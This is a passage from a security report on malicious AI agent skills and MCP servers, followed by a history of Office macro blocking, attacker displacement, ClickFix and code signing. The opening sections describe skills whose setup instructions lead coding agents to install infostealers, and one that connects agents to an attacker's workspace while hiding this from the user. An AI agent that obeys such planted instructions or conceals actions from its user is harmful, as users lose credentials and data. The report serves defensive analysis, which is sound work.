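The same attacker also published two malicious Python packages on PyPI. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. This is only one attacker, but the gap suggests that defenders were watching PyPI, the older catalogue, much more closely.

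After a skill is removed from a registry, users still have to delete installed copies themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The article also reports that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, along with hundreds of empty package names that attackers had apparently reserved for later.

### Fake improved versions

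A newer campaign, TrojanPony, also began in July 2026 and was still active in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises an investigation by the company AIR Security. The attacker published "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents such as Claude Code. The copies could work like the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them. They also carried a validly signed program that loaded malware, which then downloaded an infostealer.

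On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public GitHub repositories that still contained the malware. According to *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家, 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills under other accounts, 51 related to a fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI, and three were for fraudulent AI desktop programs. The other 20 belonged to a legitimate developer, and ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker used a stolen access token to alter them.

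These copies kept the campaign going after the original account disappeared. One malicious skill was still on skills.sh on 26 November, and it had passed three security scans.

### Malicious MCP servers

The audits in the table counted skills, so they don't show how common malicious MCP servers are, but there are individual cases. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher released a series of harmless versions, then added code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address.

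An attacker can also use a skill to connect an agent to an MCP server. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes Lark Agent, a skill that came with a server configuration and login details. Installing it connected users to the attacker's workspace, so the attacker could have obtained material that the agent saved there.

Meller warns against relying on MCP to make skills safer. An agent can ask for consent before it uses an MCP server's tools, but a skill does not have to use MCP. Its author can include scripts or tell the agent to run commands directly, and a consent screen for MCP tools would not stop either.

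### Downloads and victims

Zenity found that the fake Paperclip skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but it does not know how many people they harmed. The total is the sum of several skills' install counters, not a count of unique users. Individual counters were repeatedly near 300,000. Many of the skills came from the same repository and referred to one another, so one person may have installed several at once. In that case, much of the total would count the same installations several times.

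Installing a skill did not guarantee that the malware would run, because the agent first had to open the setup file and follow its instructions. Zenity therefore advises users to treat a computer as compromised if the malware ran on it. Otherwise, it advises them to investigate the installation as an exposure and to replace their credentials if they cannot rule out that the malware ran.

Attackers can also inflate popularity figures. Koi describes a campaign of malicious extensions for the code editor VS Code that reached 2.7 million downloads, many of them artificial. In the TrojanPony campaign, five repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, and researchers suspect the attacker inflated the number to make the repositories look credible.

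Many malicious skills have much smaller audiences. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of one fake version of ClawHub's software. For comparison, Saha and colleagues found an average of 579 downloads per skill in a random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills.

Victims of infostealers are hard to count because someone whose password or access key has been copied still has it, and may notice nothing until the thief uses it, perhaps months after the skill has disappeared from the marketplace. Trust Wallet, by contrast, could count the wallets its attacker had emptied, because the money was gone.

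## Warnings and default-off settings in Office

Macro malware needs a person to let the macro run, so Microsoft could fight it by changing what Office does when someone opens a document containing a macro. Office can warn the user and ask whether to run the macro. It can also make macros default-off, so that they run only if someone deliberately changes a setting. Microsoft has tried several versions of both since 1997. Some look very similar on screen but require quite different things of an attacker.

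### Three designs

- A **warning with a button to proceed** appears before the document opens. The user has to answer it, and one of the possible answers runs the macros.
- With a **block that one click removes**, the document opens with its macros off. A notice above the text has a button that turns them on.
- With a **block with no button at the point of decision**, the document also opens with its macros off, but nothing in the notice turns them on. The user has to go somewhere else, such as the program's settings or the file's properties, or ask an administrator.

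A warning helps the attacker because it forces a choice on someone who wants to read the document. A user can safely ignore a block, but if one click removes it, the attacker can use the document to ask for that click. If there is no button, the attacker has to talk the user through several steps outside the document.

Office has used all three designs, and it did not move steadily from the weakest to the strongest.

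| Version | What Office did by default with an unsigned macro | What the user had to do to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Office 97 | Asked before opening the file, if virus protection was on | Click "Enable Macros" |
| Excel 2000 | Asked before opening the file | Click "Enable Macros" |
| Word 2000, Office XP, Office 2003 | Disabled it, with no button to enable it | Lower the security level in the settings and reopen the file |
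| Office 2007 | Disabled it and displayed a message bar | Click "Options", "Enable this content" and "OK" |
| Office 2010 and 2013 | Disabled it and displayed a message bar | Click "Enable Content" |
| Office on Windows since 2022, for files from the internet | Disabled it, with no button to enable it | Change the file's properties |

### From a question to a block

In *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?* (2016), Will Dormann of CERT compared the macro warnings in each version of Office from 97 to 2013. He thought the Office 97 dialog was fairly clear that macros could do harm. It let the user open the document with or without macros, leave it closed, or read more about the risk. The Melissa virus still spread in 1999, but some victims may never have seen the dialog, because users could turn it off.

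According to Microsoft's *OFF97*, a later support article, the dialog also did not protect against viruses written in an older Excel macro language. The only sure way to stop every VBA macro was to rename or delete one of Office's own files, which also disabled the database program Access.

Office 2000 introduced three security levels, which Microsoft (1999) described in a white paper:

- **Low** runs all macros without a warning.
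- **Medium** asks the user about each file that contains macros, unless a source the user trusts has signed them.
- **High** runs only macros that a trusted source has signed, and disables unsigned ones.

A macro's signature shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If the signer was new to the user, Office's High security setting displayed a warning with an "Enable Macros" button that worked only after the user ticked a box to trust that signer in future.

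Microsoft wanted the High setting to protect users who "carelessly dismiss" the warning and enable a virus by accident. In the warning, which *WD2000* quotes, Microsoft told users, "It is always safe to disable macros," but added that they might lose some functionality. Someone who needed the document for work could easily read that caveat as a reason to enable macros.

The High setting also blocked macros that people relied on. In Excel 2002, cells that used unsigned custom functions could display an error instead of a result. Microsoft's *XL2002* suggested either signing the macro or changing the security level. For Word 2002 and 2003, Microsoft's *You receive a macros are disabled message when you run a macro* offered only one workaround, switching to Medium. Users who did this to run a macro in one document went back to the old warning for all documents.

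### What Office 2000 did by default

Sources disagree about whether High was the default level in Office 2000. Bontchev (2006), in *The real reason for the decline of the macro virus*, wrote that Microsoft made it the default only in later versions. Microsoft's *5-Minute Security Advisor* also gives Medium as the default for Office 2000 and High for Office XP. But the 1999 white paper gives High as the default for Word 2000, as does Microsoft's *What Is a Digital Certificate?*

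The default depended on the program. Microsoft set Word to High because there were more macro viruses for Word, but left Excel on Medium, as Microsoft's *XL2000* confirms. In June 2000 it released a security update for Outlook, its email program, that also raised Excel's level to High. Indiana University's *What is the Microsoft Outlook E-mail Security Update?* lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook as well. Bontchev was therefore right about Excel but wrong about Word. Both programs were on High in Office XP (2001), so Molyett, a researcher at Cisco's security group Talos, is too late in dating the change to Office 2003.

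### Whether the block was silent

The sources also differ on what users saw when Office disabled an unsigned macro. Bontchev and Microsoft's white paper both call the block silent, and Microsoft's *Using Signed Office VBA Projects* says it happened "without notification". But Dormann found that Office 2000 showed a dialog with two buttons. "OK" opened the document with its macros off, and "Help" explained the risks. He describes Office XP and 2003 as similar.

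Microsoft's support articles suggest that both accounts are partly right. When a user opened a workbook, Excel 2002 could display a message that its macros were off because the security level was high. Word 2002 and 2003 could open a document without a message and display one only if the user tried to run a macro. Excel 2000 on High displayed a message if the user clicked a button linked to a macro, but not if a macro failed to start automatically. Many viruses relied on starting automatically, so people who opened infected files might have noticed nothing.

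The block was only sometimes silent, but none of these messages had a button for enabling an unsigned macro. This matters for Bontchev's argument because he thought the silence was crucial.

### The message bar and "Enable Content"

Microsoft replaced the dialogs in 2007, having decided to stop asking questions that users might not be able to answer. According to Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system*, most organisations had compromised between security and convenience by letting users decide about macros. Most users accepted the risk to get on with their work, and they treated files from the internet the same as files written by colleagues.

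Office 2007 opened documents with their macros off and displayed a notice in a bar above the text that some content had been disabled. The user could read and edit the document without responding. To run the macros, the user had to click "Options", which opened an explanation of the risk, and then choose to enable them. Dormann considered this reasonable because the default was safe and the explanation was on the same screen as the choice.

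But the new version was less strict for anyone who had kept the default settings in Office 2003. Microsoft's guide for administrators matches the new default to the old Medium level. To get the equivalent of High, an administrator had to choose a setting that notified users only about signed macros. By default, Word 2003 blocked unsigned macros without offering a button to enable them, whereas users of the new version could run them in three clicks.

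Office 2007 also gave documents that could contain macros their own file formats. Word's new standard format, .docx, could not contain macros, but .docm could. In principle, people could recognise a risky file by its name, but Molyett found that Office did not fully enforce the distinction and that attackers were disguising macro files as other types.

Office 2010 reduced the three clicks to one. The message bar now had an "Enable Content" button, which ran the macros without first showing an explanation of what they might do. Dormann called this "a step backwards". To see an explanation, the user had to click on the words "Macros have been disabled". Dormann, a security specialist, did not realise that the words were clickable until he had almost finished his article about the feature. Office 2013 appeared to work in the same way.

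Once a user clicked "Enable Content", Office treated the file as a trusted document. Microsoft notes that the file's macros could then keep running, so an attacker needed to deceive the user only once per file.

### Protected View

Office 2010 added one new obstacle, Protected View, which opens a document in a sandbox where the user can read it but its macros and other active content cannot run. Users can therefore read a suspicious file safely, as long as they stay in Protected View.

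Clicking "Enable Editing" takes the file out of Protected View so the user can edit it, but the macros still need the user's permission to run. An attacker who emailed a macro document therefore usually needed the user to click twice, once to leave Protected View and once to enable the macros. Check Point Research's history of macro malware treats the two steps as one and incorrectly describes "Enable Editing" as the button that ran the macro.

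The extra click gave limited protection because the attacker could ask for both clicks in the same message. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* describes an imaginary employee who opens an attachment in Protected View. A prominent message at the top of the document gives instructions, and he leaves Protected View because he believes this will let him see the contents. Protected View would already show him any genuine text, but the attacker has made the document look as if its contents are hidden.

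### The optional block of 2016

In March 2016, Microsoft introduced a setting that let employers block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. In Microsoft's example, the setting protects an imaginary employee whose employer has turned it on. When he leaves Protected View, he sees a notice that his administrator has blocked the macros, and he cannot enable them from within the document.

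Microsoft had good reason to offer this setting, since data from its email security service showed that 98% of threats aimed at Office used macros. That figure counts attacks the service detected, which may not have infected anyone, but it shows that attackers relied heavily on a feature most recipients of their documents did not need. Administrators' main request was for Microsoft to add the setting to Office 2013, which it did in September 2016, according to Microsoft's *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016).

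Dormann recommended going further and disabling macros without notification wherever people did not need them. He imagined an organisation of 10,000 people where the only macro users were 10 finance staff, who used them only in Excel. The organisation could disable macros for everyone else and let the finance staff run only signed macros, and only in Excel. This would stop most attacks without interfering with anyone's work.

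The 2016 setting was weak because somebody had to turn it on. Ducklin points out in *Office macro security* that this required either an administrator who could change it across a network or a user who knew how to edit obscure Windows settings. That was especially difficult for small businesses and people at home. Check Point Research gives the similar example of a hypothetical 17-year-old who has free antivirus software and no security staff. No organisation would set a policy for her, so only Microsoft could protect her, by changing the default.

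Office already blocked macros from the internet by default in Windows 10 S, a restricted edition of Windows, before Microsoft announced the same change for Office on Windows in general. Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* was last updated in February 2021, a year before that announcement.

### The Mark of the Web

To block macros only in files from the internet, Office has to know where a file came from. It relies on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows adds to files from untrusted places. These include email attachments and downloads from a browser. The label contains a number for one of five zones:

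| Number | Zone |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user's own computer |
| 1 | The organisation's internal network |
| 2 | Trusted sites |
| 3 | The internet |
| 4 | Restricted sites |

Office blocks macros by default if a file's zone number is 3 (internet), but not if it is 2 (trusted sites). A company that keeps its spreadsheets on a cloud service can therefore exempt them by having its administrator list the service as a trusted site. Microsoft recommended this to a customer who did not want Office to block macros in files from SharePoint, its document-sharing service.

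The label records only where a file came from, not whether its macros are harmful, so Office blocks a useful macro from a client and a malicious one from a stranger in the same way. Office does not apply the block to files without the label, whatever they contain. Files that Microsoft's OneDrive program copies to a computer, for example, do not carry it. Attachments from colleagues usually don't either, as Microsoft explained to a customer who noticed that the same spreadsheet acquired the label when he forwarded it out of the company and back in. This is convenient for colleagues who share macros, but it would also help an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account.

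### How the 2022 block works

Microsoft announced the new default in February 2022 and, after a brief rollback, began releasing it to most subscribers in July. It first applied to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio on Windows. Publisher followed in February 2023 and Project in August 2024. Office for Mac, phones and the web did not change.

When a user opens a file that has macros and the Mark of the Web, Office goes through these checks in order:

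1. If the file is in a folder that the user or an administrator has marked as a trusted location, the macros run.
2. If a publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the organisation has a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled the macros in this file before the 2022 change, they still run.
5. In all other cases, Office blocks the macros.

Only the last step was new. Office now shows a banner with a "Learn More" button there, instead of the old "Enable Content" button. The fourth step means people don't have to approve their old files again, but it also preserves any mistakes they made before the change.

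"Learn More" leads to Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*. Microsoft advises there that nobody needs macros just to read a document in Word, and that no legitimate company will make a customer open an Excel file to cancel an order. These are direct answers to common lures. Users who still want the macros usually have to do the following:

1. Save the file and find it in File Explorer, the Windows program for managing files.
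2. Right-click the file and choose "Properties".
3. Tick "Unblock" at the bottom of the "General" tab and click "OK".
4. Open the file again.

This removes the Mark of the Web from that file. An attacker can still ask a victim to do it, but the request is longer and stranger than a request to click a button, and the victim has to leave the document, which gives them time to become suspicious.

The 2022 block is better designed than the High security level of Office 2000 in one respect, because "Unblock" makes an exception for a single file. A user who needed an unsigned macro in Office 2000 could lower the security level, which weakened protection for every later document.

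### Bontchev's argument

Bontchev, an antivirus researcher at the Icelandic company FRISK Software, had already argued in January 2006 that the only measure that had worked against macro viruses was a block with no button to override it. He was replying to Peter Cooper of the security company Sophos, who had attributed the decline of macro viruses to more careful users, the limits of the macro language, and mail servers that blocked Office attachments from unknown senders. Bontchev rejected all three explanations. He had never come across a mail server that blocked attachments this way, and he thought users would object loudly to one.

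His own argument has six premises:

1. Macro viruses had declined since a peak in April 2000.
2. Users had not become more careful. Worms that relied on people opening an attached program were still common, and it was unlikely that the same people had learned to avoid only documents.
3. Warnings did not work, because most users would click "OK" without thinking.
4. A silent block did work. Users did not know that the document had macros, so nothing tempted them to run them.
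5. The block caused little inconvenience, because people often exchange documents but very rarely exchange macros. They mostly use macros that they wrote themselves or bought from a legitimate vendor, and the author can sign both kinds.
6. Virus writers could sign their macros too, but not with a key that the victim trusted. The few who tried had no significant success.

Bontchev concluded that silent blocking by default, rather than education or warnings, had reduced macro malware from a major threat to a minor annoyance. He regretted that the same policy would not work for ordinary programs, because people do send those to each other.

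The fifth premise explains why Microsoft could keep such a strict default. If most users had needed macros from other people, they would have turned the block off or demanded its removal. The 2022 change showed that this premise is true of most people but not all. Ducklin writes that the change affected more users, and inconvenienced them more, than one might have expected. Many of them shared files through cloud services. One customer, whose business made Excel reports, complained on Microsoft's announcement page that his clients contacted him daily about blocked macros. Microsoft kept the block despite such complaints.

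The third premise also has good support, since Microsoft itself came to believe that most users dismissed warnings. The fourth needs correcting because some versions of Office did tell users that a document had macros. But Bontchev's reasoning still holds if the lack of a button to run the macros mattered more than the lack of a notice. A user who sees a notice without a button may be curious about the macros, but cannot run them on impulse.

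Word 2000 had the block from 1999, and the Outlook update extended it to other programs in June 2000. These dates fit Bontchev's explanation better than his own do. He believed that the block became a default only after Office 2000, but he also wrote that the decline began in April 2000, about a year before Office XP came out. Many people were still using older versions, but a block can stop a virus that copies itself without being on every computer. If each infected computer would normally infect three others, and 70% of computers block the virus, each infected one will infect only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak will shrink.

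It is hard to give the block all the credit, though, because the Outlook update also protected the address book, which Melissa had used to email itself to new victims. Microsoft said Outlook would now display a dialog when another program tried to read the address book or send email for the user. Bontchev dismissed Microsoft's other measures, including limits on mass mailing, as easy to get around or otherwise ineffective. He may have been right, but the two protections arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

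The update also fits his point about what people exchange. Outlook refused to open many kinds of attachment that could contain code, but it still allowed Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Microsoft's *Description of known interoperability issues with the Outlook E-mail Security update* explains that these programs had their own macro security. Access did not, so Outlook blocked its files. Microsoft could let people keep exchanging documents because it could disable just the macros.

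Bontchev argued largely by ruling out the alternatives and gave no figures on infections under different settings. He also had a personal interest, since he was one of the experts who had originally suggested the block.

### Two rival explanations

Check Point Research's explanation is that macros were of little use to criminals who wanted money, but Bontchev pointed out that a macro could install another program to do what VBA could not. Many macro viruses already did this, so the obstacle was not technical. Criminals relied on the method in the 2010s, and Check Point Research suggests that they had not thought of it earlier. Even so, criminals may have believed before then that macros were useless to them, which would help explain why few tried to get around the block.

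Molyett attributes the decline to users becoming more aware in the late 1990s and early 2000s that they needed to disable macros. He gives no evidence for this. He also says that Office began to disable macros by default, which is another possible explanation, because that setting protects people who know nothing about macros.

Bontchev argues against this explanation by noting that people continued to open attached programs. This evidence is persuasive but not decisive, because people can learn about one danger and not another. Check Point Research believes that by 2012 users had learned to avoid attached programs but still opened documents. Users in 2000 could similarly have learned to fear macros while still opening programs. But their caution would then have had to disappear within about a decade, since so many people later followed instructions in documents to enable macros. A simpler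 explanation is that most users were never especially cautious, and that Office stopped protecting them when it gave them a button to enable macros.

### The return of macro malware

Events after 2007 provide a partial test of Bontchev's argument. Microsoft gave users a way to enable unsigned macros from within the document and made it easier in 2010. By 2014, macro malware was again a serious problem. In June 2016, the US government warned of its resurgence in CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware*. Dormann partly blamed the design of Office, which he said had made the wrong decision much easier. This is what one would expect from Bontchev's third premise, because users enabled macros when they were given an easy way to do so.

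The first large campaigns came in 2014, seven years after the release of Office 2007, which suggests that the button was not the only cause. Organisations took some of that time to replace their old versions, but criminals also had to start using documents as droppers and to need a replacement for attached programs. One-click enabling made it easy to meet the demand for macro malware, but it probably did not create that demand.

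A partial defence was less effective against the new malware because of how it spread. Melissa depended on each victim to infect others, so the outbreak would shrink if enough computers blocked it. The criminals of the 2010s sent the emails themselves. If one recipient in a thousand enabled the macros, a million emails would produce a thousand victims, and protecting half of the recipients would still leave about 500. The optional 2016 policy could protect the organisations that adopted it, but it could not make the method unprofitable while so many other people still had the button to enable macros.

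The 2022 block reached many of those people, and attackers' use of macros fell sharply after Microsoft announced it. This is hard to reconcile with Check Point Research's explanation of the first decline, because by 2022 criminals knew how to make money from macros and VBA could still do everything they needed. Bontchev's explanation fits better, since Microsoft's main change was to remove the button.

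## What attackers did after macros were blocked

Macro attacks dropped sharply after Microsoft announced its 2022 block, but we cannot infer from this that there were fewer attacks in total or that attacks did less harm. If a gang that emails 100 macro documents a month switches to 100 malicious shortcuts, its macro attacks fall to zero but its total stays the same. If the shortcuts fool more people, the harm increases.

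When a defender blocks one method of attack, attackers may switch to another (displacement), carry out fewer attacks overall (reduction), or do some of both. If a gang made 100 macro attacks a month before the block and could manage only 60 with shortcut files afterwards, the block would have displaced 60 attacks and prevented 40.

Harm can also fall without a drop in attacks. In the first half of 2026, the security company ESET (2026) saw no slowdown in ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. But it cites data from several sources showing that a declining share of victims pay.

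### What Proofpoint counted

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), from the email security company Proofpoint, reports that the number of campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint's researchers manually analyse malicious emails and group them into campaigns. The figure covers both VBA and XL4, an older macro language that works only in Excel.

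Over the same period, campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Container files, such as ZIP archives and disk images (single-file copies of a disk's contents), hold other files. A shortcut is a small file that opens another file or program.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) gives approximate counts behind these percentages.

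| What the campaigns used | October 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | About 21 | Down about 70% |
| Container files and shortcuts | About 70 | Close to 200 | Up nearly 175% |
| Shortcuts alone | Under 10 | Just over 70 | Up 1,675% |

October 2021 was a fairly normal month. Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023) cites Proofpoint's count of more than 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month. The June figure is still about 64% below that average.

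The counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, because a campaign of a few hundred emails counts the same as one of a million. The rows of the table also can't be added to get a total, because a container can hold a macro document, so one campaign may belong in two rows. A single large group can also change the results. XL4 campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind Emotet was unusually busy.

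*Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action* (Mello, 2022) reports a 1,600% rise in all tactics other than macros, a figure given by Sherrod DeGrippo, a vice-president of Proofpoint. It is not comparable with the other Proofpoint figures, because she was probably referring to shortcuts alone, for which the published increase was 1,675%. That percentage is so large because attackers had hardly used shortcuts before. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce it, but that is only 67 more campaigns, while the 175% rise in containers and shortcuts together represents roughly 120 to 130 more.

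### Why macros declined before the block arrived

Microsoft announced restrictions on XL4 macros in October 2021 and on VBA macros in February 2022. According to The Stack's *Hackers switch to ISO, RAR, LNK, as Microsoft blocks Macros* (2022), the VBA block reached users of a preview version on 12 April and began to reach ordinary subscribers on 27 July. Microsoft had not yet set dates for the slower update schedules it offers to businesses.

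Proofpoint's data end in June, so most people who received a malicious VBA document during the period could still enable its macros with one click. The block itself therefore cannot explain most of the decline. XL4 is a partial exception, because Microsoft had already disabled those macros by default for Microsoft 365 customers. But VBA campaigns, counted separately, still fell by about 70%.

DeGrippo's explanation is that attackers began looking for ways around the block as soon as they heard the announcements, and were ready before it took effect. *TTP Advisory*, issued by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 20 June 2022, also attributes the change in criminals' tactics to the new treatment of macros. This is plausible, since a criminal who depends on one method has good reason to test another before the first stops working. But both accounts infer the attackers' motives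 mainly from the timing.

Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary was more cautious. He told Mello that there was probably "a confluence of factors", including greater scrutiny of macros across the industry, and that attackers had been diversifying for years. Proofpoint's data also shows a slight rise in VBA campaigns in March and April, just after Microsoft's announcement, which fits the announcement theory poorly. Several groups contributed to the increase. They may have needed a few months to prepare a replacement, or may have wanted to use macros while they still could.

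DeGrippo also said that Microsoft's brief rollback in July had no notable effect. This would support her view that attackers cared more about Microsoft's long-term plans than about the current setting, but the published data stop before the rollback.

Later figures make Donohue's other causes look less important. Macros barely appeared in the campaigns Proofpoint tracked during nearly the first six months of 2023 (Computer Weekly, 2023). IBM, which counted emails rather than campaigns, found 93% less spam with malicious VBA documents in 2023 than in the year before, and almost none after late March. Gradual diversification could explain a decline in macros, but probably not the near disappearance of a method that still worked. The announcement probably triggered most of the decline, and the block then made it last.

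### Disk images, shortcuts and OneNote files

Attackers first exploited a gap in the Mark of the Web, the label Office uses to recognise files from the internet. When someone downloaded a container file, Windows labelled the container but not necessarily the files inside it, so a macro document without the label still opened with the old "Enable Content" button. Attackers could also leave out macros and put a shortcut or program in the container to install the malware.

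Microsoft could have foreseen this, because the security firm Outflank had demonstrated ways around the label in 2020, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Attackers adopted these methods quickly once they needed them. Proofpoint was tracking 15 groups that used ISO disk images, and more than half had started using them after January 2022. At least ten groups began using shortcut files after February.

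Attackers next turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. An attacker could embed a harmful file in a OneNote document and persuade the reader to open it. Proofpoint counted six such campaigns in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. TA577, a group that breaks into computers and passes the access to other criminals, had run one by the end of January.

Microsoft then quietly changed how OneNote handled the Mark of the Web for attached files, according to the security company WithSecure. SecurityWeek reports that the change made abuse harder but did not end it. IBM describes the OneNote campaigns as short-lived.

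None of these methods became as standard as macros had been. Proofpoint's follow-up report, *Crime Finds a Way*, describes attackers testing old file types and unusual combinations of steps without settling on one reliable technique. Some of the more sophisticated groups had the time and money to develop their own methods, which others copied within weeks or months.

### ClickFix

In ClickFix, the attacker persuades people to run a harmful command themselves. A web page shows the victim a fake error message, browser update or CAPTCHA (a test to prove that a visitor is human) and tells them to copy a command and paste it where the operating system will run it. The command downloads malware, often an infostealer. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* dates the technique's rise as a leading way to deliver infostealers to late 2024.

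The 2022 block cannot stop this because the victim does not open an Office document. Filters for email attachments and downloads can miss it too, since the victim at first receives only text on a web page. Palmer (2026), in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*, adds that many security programs treat the command as legitimate because the user entered it.

Victims of macro documents only had to click "Enable Content", whereas ClickFix victims have to leave the page, open another program and paste in something they probably do not understand. The success of ClickFix suggests that extra steps alone will not protect people if the instructions look official. The fake setup steps in malicious skills on ClawHub also rely on people's willingness to follow instructions.

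Several companies have published recent figures on ClickFix, each with its own measure:

- It accounted for 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team studied how attackers first got in during 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026).
- ESET's detections more than doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The lures had spread to AI-themed help pages and browser extensions.
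- The security company ReliaQuest found that it was the leading way to deliver malware between March and May 2026, as Palmer reports.
- Netskope's figures from autumn 2026 rank it first worldwide, but 31% below the previous period.

The drop in Netskope's data may be the start of a decline or just a quieter period.

Apple has added a defence to macOS that scans commands pasted into Terminal, the usual program for running them, and warns the user if one looks malicious. Attackers responded by sending victims to Script Editor, another Apple program that can run commands. They changed little else about the method, so this was displacement on a very small scale.

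### Did total attacks or harm fall?

There may have been a real reduction in attacks after 2022. Barracuda's *AI storm on the cybersecurity horizon* (2024) cites IBM's finding that phishing attacks fell by 44% in 2023, which contributed to a 12% fall in ransomware attacks on enterprises. But IBM also reported a 266% increase in the use of infostealers that year, and growing interest in them among groups that had specialised in ransomware. Some attackers may therefore have changed what they stole as well as how they got in.

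IBM's *Manufacturing Most Extorted Industry; Email Thread Hijacking Attempts Spike* (2023) reports that ransomware's share of incidents fell by only four percentage points from 2021 to 2022, the year macro use collapsed. IBM also says defenders had become better at detecting and preventing ransomware, so the macro block may have contributed little even to this small drop.

A method's share of incidents also doesn't show whether the number of attacks using it rose or fell. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) gives an example from the security group Cisco Talos. Attacks through flaws in internet-facing software peaked at 62% of Talos's cases, then fell to 18% in the first quarter of 2026. Phishing became the leading method, accounting for over a third of the cases where Talos could identify the entry route.

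Phishing's share of cases could have risen without any increase in phishing. For example, 62 of 100 cases might begin with a software flaw, 20 with phishing and 18 in other ways. If better patching cuts the 62 to 10 and nothing else changes, the same 20 phishing cases make up 42% of the total instead of 20%.

In each of two years, Microsoft (2025) could not determine how attackers got in for about a fifth of the incidents it responded to. If macros were more or less common in those incidents than in the others, the published shares would be misleading.

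Many email attackers now work without malware. In the second quarter of 2026, malware made up only 4–6% of malicious payloads in email, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). The other 94–96% tried to steal login details, usually with a fake sign-in page. Someone who gives away a password can lose as much as someone who runs a macro, but would not be included in a count of malware infections.

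The same report describes a case where displacement was far from complete. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that supplied criminals with phishing tools. Messages linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, a drop of 92%, and no other service replaced it at a similar scale. Many criminals had used Tycoon2FA for phishing pages hidden behind a CAPTCHA, and these also fell by more than 81% between March and June.

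Even so, Microsoft detected 2.4 billion phishing threats by email in June. The drop in Tycoon2FA's messages would be less than 1% of that. Malicious calls through Microsoft Teams had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, although there is no evidence that Tycoon2FA's former customers made them. The case also differs from the macro block because Tycoon2FA's customers depended on one supplier, whereas anyone could write a macro or copy someone else's.

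### Displacement or higher costs

One reading of this history is that blocking a method only moves attackers to another, so the macro block did more to protect Office than to protect users. Attackers had alternatives ready before the block reached most users, and they later adopted ClickFix, another simple way to deceive people. Microsoft (2026) still describes people as a heavily exploited way in and names ClickFix among the techniques.

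The other interpretation is that the block made attacks harder and drove out the least able attackers. Criminals lost an easy method that had worked for years, and they had to keep replacing the methods they tried next. A group with programmers could do this, but a spammer who had bought a basic macro kit might have given up. Tim Bandos of the security company Xcitium told Mello that attackers were testing new methods because they were "clearly not as successful" as before.

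The second reading fits fairly well with 2022 and 2023, when no method lasted long. It is less convincing for the years since ClickFix became common, because an unskilled criminal can copy a ClickFix page much as he could copy a macro document. He still has to bring people to the page, though, often through a hacked website, which may be harder than sending an email. But unskilled criminals could always copy skilled ones, so their disadvantage may have been brief.

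To decide between the interpretations, researchers would need to count compromised computers and accounts across all entry routes, using the same method before and after macros were blocked. No published study appears to have done this. Proofpoint counted campaigns, IBM counted emails and incidents, and ESET counted detections, which include attacks its software stopped.

Data on the criminals would help too. If the block drove out the least skilled attackers, the number of active groups should have fallen and fewer new ones appeared. If it raised attackers' costs, the price criminals charge each other for access to an infected computer should have risen, unless demand also fell.

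Microsoft could also compare infection rates between customers who had the block and similar customers who did not yet have it. Preview users received it in April 2022, most subscribers from July and some businesses later, so both groups existed for several months. A difference would show how much the block protected people who had it, but it would miss any benefit to people without it, because attackers who gave up on the technique stopped sending macros to both groups.

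## What signatures and publisher identity prove

The 2022 block in Office makes an exception for macros signed by a publisher that the computer trusts. Code signing means attaching a cryptographic signature that shows who signed a file and that it has not changed since. People who see a valid signature, or a "verified" publisher, often run four separate claims together:

- This file is unchanged.
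- This party signed it.
- This party is who it says it is.
- This file is safe.

A signature is strong evidence that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. It cannot show that the file is safe, and someone has to check the key holder's identity separately.

### How signing works

1. The publisher creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and gives out the other.
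2. To sign a file, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. A common type is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single character produces a completely different hash.
3. The software uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and attaches it to the file.
4. The user's computer computes the hash again from the file it received. It then uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

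If someone has altered the file, the signature check fails. An attacker without the private key cannot make a new signature that matches the public key. But if the user's computer skips the check, the signature gives no protection.

A signature also covers only what the publisher signed. An Office macro signature covers the macros but not the document's text. Microsoft once found a flaw that could let someone tamper with signed macros without invalidating the signature, and introduced a new signature format to fix it.

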